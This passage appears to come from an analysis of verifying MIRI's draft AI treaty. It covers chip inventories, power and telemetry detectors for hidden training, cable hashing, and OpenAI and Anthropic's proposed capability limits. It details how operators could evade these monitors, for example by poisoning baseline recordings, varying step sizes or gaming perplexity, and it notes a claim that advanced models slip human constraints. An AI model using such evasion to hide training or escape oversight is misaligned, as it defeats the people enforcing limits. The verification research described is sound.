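Shortly after the fourth year, a training run that needed no approval would produce a model as capable as those the treaty had originally banned. A secret run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match a run 81 times larger at signing, which is close to Biden's reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that MIRI cites, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

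The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Members would have to stop work on better training methods for general-purpose models, on more efficient AI chips, and on ways to train a model across scattered sites. The last restriction matters because a hundred separate clusters of 16 chips, if combined without loss, could do in a week what one of them does in about two years. Even if a partly effective research ban only reduced the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the approval threshold would cover such runs for about 11 years instead of four.

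### Finding the chips

MIRI's draft gives each member 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, move it to a declared site, and register the number, type and serial numbers of its chips. No country appears to have attempted such an inventory. Intelligence services can probably already locate sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents from their buildings, substations and heat. MIRI is unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and thinks those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. In an appendix, MIRI expects the smallest covered clusters to go unregistered until the second year, long after the 120-day deadline in the draft's text.

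Sales records would lead investigators to most chips but not to smuggled ones. MIRI thinks smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Someone with 100,000 of them in one building could break the training ban within hours, but the chips alone would draw 70 megawatts, and the power lines would show up on satellite images. If the chips were split into 6,250 groups of 16, they would be almost undetectable, but they would be of little use together unless methods for training across scattered sites improved.

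Location-reporting software like Nvidia's would help against private smugglers, but MIRI expects a determined government to defeat it, and an owner could decline the software update that installs it. Stronger safeguards inside the chips are still a proposal. MIRI relies on a 2024 estimate that engineers would need two to five years to build safeguards that a capable state could not easily break, and in late 2025 it knew of no significant progress.

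On-site inspection has a long record in other fields. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 other sensors and has attached more than 23,000 seals to nuclear equipment. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors spent 13 years outside former missile factories, where they could weigh and sometimes x-ray departing vehicles. A data center is easy to recognize from the inside, and inspectors can count its chips. If nobody can establish what the chips are doing, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch them off, which is the easiest condition to check but the most expensive for the owner.

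The treaty could fail because the United States and China could each block surprise inspections of their own territory. A member would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the council, which would include both countries, agreed unanimously. The other country would learn something from a refusal, but its only remaining responses might be those in Article XII.

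### Telling training from other work

If a treaty bans large training runs but allows inference (running finished models), verifiers have to tell the two apart on the same chips, even when the operator mixes them to hide the training. Several teams tested ways of doing this in 2026.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors already inside Nvidia chips, which measure things such as power, temperature and memory use. They ran 162 kinds of work on nine chip models, then spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training and teaching their software to recognize each disguise. The sensor readings reveal nothing about a model's weights or data, and collecting them does not slow the chips. But the readings pass through the operator's own computers, so a government could forge them. Nobody has yet built the tamper-proof reporting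 that would prevent this.

An inspector's own sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Training stands out because the chip's power dips briefly whenever it updates the model's weights. They also tested four ways to disguise training. The hardest to detect mixed small updates to a fraction of the model with ordinary inference. The four methods slowed training by 28 to 69 percent compared with fully retraining the same model.

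*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe on one H200 but trained its detector only on permitted work, so that anything else raises an alarm. Inspectors then do not have to guess how a cheater might disguise training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used a single meter for a whole building, which inspectors could more easily install and guard. Many chips working on one training run compute hard and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the method tracks this rhythm as it drifts. The building data came from a simulation.

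| Test | What it measured | Result on ordinary work | Result on hidden training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in sensors, nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy, 3% false positives | 43–87% on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% on the hardest disguise, at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Current to one H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | Caught all 188 episodes |
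| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a building | At least 96% detection at 1% false alarms | At least 87% of day-long runs |

The results are encouraging for such a young field, but they are far from a working inspection system. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip, but at that rate a data center with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. The rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Since a large training run uses many chips at once, inspectors could ignore any alarm that neighboring chips did not share, but nobody has tested whether that works.

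Kimpson also found ways to defeat his own detector. Inspectors would first record the operator's permitted work, and the operator could secretly include some training in it. Adding about 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording made one form of hidden training undetectable, and the detector raised no extra alarms to warn the inspector. Running some known training as a check did not expose the problem, because the detector still caught training that ran openly. Honest mistakes can have the same result. When the inspectors' main recording left out idle time but their recording for setting the alarm level included it, the detector missed all 188 episodes without any warning.

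The building meter is harder to corrupt, but an operator can still evade it. Varying the size of each training step widely hides up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, although over a full day the meter catches at least 87 percent of runs that use this trick. In small experiments, such irregular training needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to get the same result, which means roughly two to four times as many chips or as much time. Longer runs give the meter more chances to detect them, but a disguise that works one day may well work the next. Any other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the meter.

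A power meter is a poor way to measure how much computing took place. The energy a chip uses for one operation depends on its voltage, the data and the number format, all of which the operator controls. A cheater can use less energy than expected on the declared work and use the rest for hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In theory, a power reading could fail to rule out hidden work equal to as much as 116 percent of the machine's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41 percent.

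The ceiling fell to 5.9 percent if inspectors could re-run the declared work under the same conditions and the operator accepted further restrictions. If this figure for older chips also applied to H100s, 5.9 percent of peak capacity in a data center with 100,000 of them would still reach 10^24 FLOP in about a day. Inspectors therefore could not enforce MIRI's ban with a meter that only adds up energy, and would also need methods that recognize training.

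### Watching the cables

Inspectors could also monitor the data entering and leaving a data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device on every outside cable that computes hashes, short codes that identify a piece of data without revealing it, and sends the inspectors nothing else. Inspectors could later choose some hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where computers would re-run the work. If one record in 1,000 were false, checking 3,200 records would have a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one false one. The operator could watch the hashes leave, so it would not have to trust the inspectors' equipment.

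Nobody has built this design, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device is meant to stop an operator from sending the results of hidden training out through the monitored cables. It would not detect the training itself, and guards would still have to stop people from leaving with a storage drive. Re-running the work exactly is also an unsolved problem, because a model's outputs can vary slightly between runs.

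MIRI suggests a simpler measure: connecting chips with slow cables. With 2025 algorithms, training needed far faster links than inference, so a cluster with slow cables could serve customers but could hardly train a large model. Better methods for training over slow links would make this measure ineffective, which is another reason MIRI wants to stop research on them.

### Watching the researchers

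A ban on research is harder to verify than a ban on training because research does not require a data center, and a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and thinks a few hundred of them are critical. Its draft treaty would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside risky organizations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum with their families, but a Chinese engineer who reported a secret military project would still be taking a grave risk. Governments have used asylum and interviews in nuclear matters but have not tested them for enforcing limits on AI.

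AI models that do research are a newer problem. In August 2025 MIRI thought that existing models probably could not advance the field much by themselves, so its draft lets companies keep running them. By late 2026 models were doing a growing share of the research at leading companies. A treaty signed now would have to cover what the permitted models are working on, which inspectors cannot learn by measuring power use.

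### Secrets and the "AI cartel"

Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" argument, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, implies that inspection of this kind is bound to fail. They say that states accepted IAEA inspectors because nuclear plants are isolated from the rest of a country's economy and armed forces, so a visit to a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft. They argue that AI is not isolated in this way, and that governments will refuse to show inspectors their algorithms, training data and deployment plans, however good their political relations.

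One reply to Vaynman and Volpe, who consider how to separate military AI from civilian AI, is that a limit on training applies whatever a model is for. MIRI's draft would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP, military or civilian, and an inspector can enforce that ban without learning the run's purpose. Power meters and hashes are attempts to give inspectors only the information they need for this. Much of the draft is still open to the objection, because inspectors from both countries would see all the code and training data for medium-sized runs, although they could not take copies away.

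Sensors can also reveal more than inspectors need. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used electrical and magnetic signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, so a Chinese current probe in an American data center could be an effective spying device. The operator would want to limit what the probe records and who can see the raw signal. Gargiulo and Kulp found that detection still worked well when they discarded most of the signal's detail, but it is an open question whether the coarser signal would still reveal secrets.

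Inspection could also make an attack easier, as Coe and Vaynman's model predicts. MIRI wants this to some extent, and its draft gathers chips into registered sites partly so that other members can disable them if a government breaks the rules. But an enemy with other motives could also use the register as a list of targets. Iran cites this fear as a reason to keep inspectors out.

Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping military uses of AI recognizable instead of trying to control AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to carry digital watermarks, use distinctive hardware, run on isolated networks or keep an auditable record of their decisions. Members would sell advanced military AI only to customers that accepted the same standards. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets.

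Governments have made weapons easier to tell apart from similar technology before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union launched their long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in remote underground silos while the space rockets still stood above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Neither government made this change for the sake of arms control.

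The cartel would also be hard to verify. A cheater would leave the watermark off its weapon and pass it off as civilian, so inspectors would again have to search civilian systems for hidden military uses. More importantly, the cartel would do nothing about a civilian company that built a superintelligence and lost control of it. A cartel makes sense if Vaynman and Volpe are right to expect that no country will gain a long or decisive lead in AI. Someone who fears a decisive breakthrough or a loss of control would also need limits on development.

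They also argue that AI lacks the bottlenecks that would let one country set the rules. That is true of algorithms, but much less true of chips. According to MIRI, TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, only ASML makes a machine essential to producing them, and two or three firms dominate the market for the memory these processors use. American export controls have leaked despite these bottlenecks. A treaty would have an advantage over export controls because China, the main buyer of smuggled chips, would have agreed to help stop the leaks.

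### Talks between governments

Washington and Beijing are still far from negotiating anything like MIRI's draft. The channel their leaders ordered in May 2026 resembles an early step in MIRI's six-stage path. That path moves from public declarations to regular contact between senior officials, confidential disclosures about powerful systems, and advance notice of large training runs before it reaches any limits. It builds on a 2024 agreement between the two countries to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. According to the Chinese account, the Shenzhen meeting in November added a promise of more cooperation on AI.

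Each side doubts that the other would stop. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might carry on. Verification is meant to address this reasonable worry.

*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published in November 2026 in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Its publication there suggests that the argument about losing control has reached people close to the leadership. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not commit Beijing to anything,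 and China may also see AI safety as a way to win support for rules that slow American firms. But it weakens the common assumption that Chinese officials regard superintelligence as an American obsession. In Tan's model, a state's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, so a public warning from Beijing matters more than a private one.

### Proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI labs agree on how far their models may exceed human ability. The limit would rise over time, and a lab could pass each level only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

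They suggest perplexity as the yardstick, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of about 8, and a better model scores lower. Its practical advantages over most tests are that it gives a single number and that a developer can watch it fall during training and stop before crossing a limit.

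Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought limiting it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. This training can make a model much better at writing software or planning an attack without making it any better at predicting text.

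MIRI's draft closes that gap by counting reinforcement learning toward its ceilings on training computation. It has the opposite weakness, since a cap on computation does not account for better algorithms. A limit that combined the two measures would be harder to evade than either alone, because a developer would have to find a method that used little computation, left text prediction unchanged and still made the model more dangerous.

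A perplexity limit would also need inspection, since a lab could report the score of a weaker model and keep a stronger one for internal use. A deal among American labs would not bind Chinese ones. MIRI estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere.
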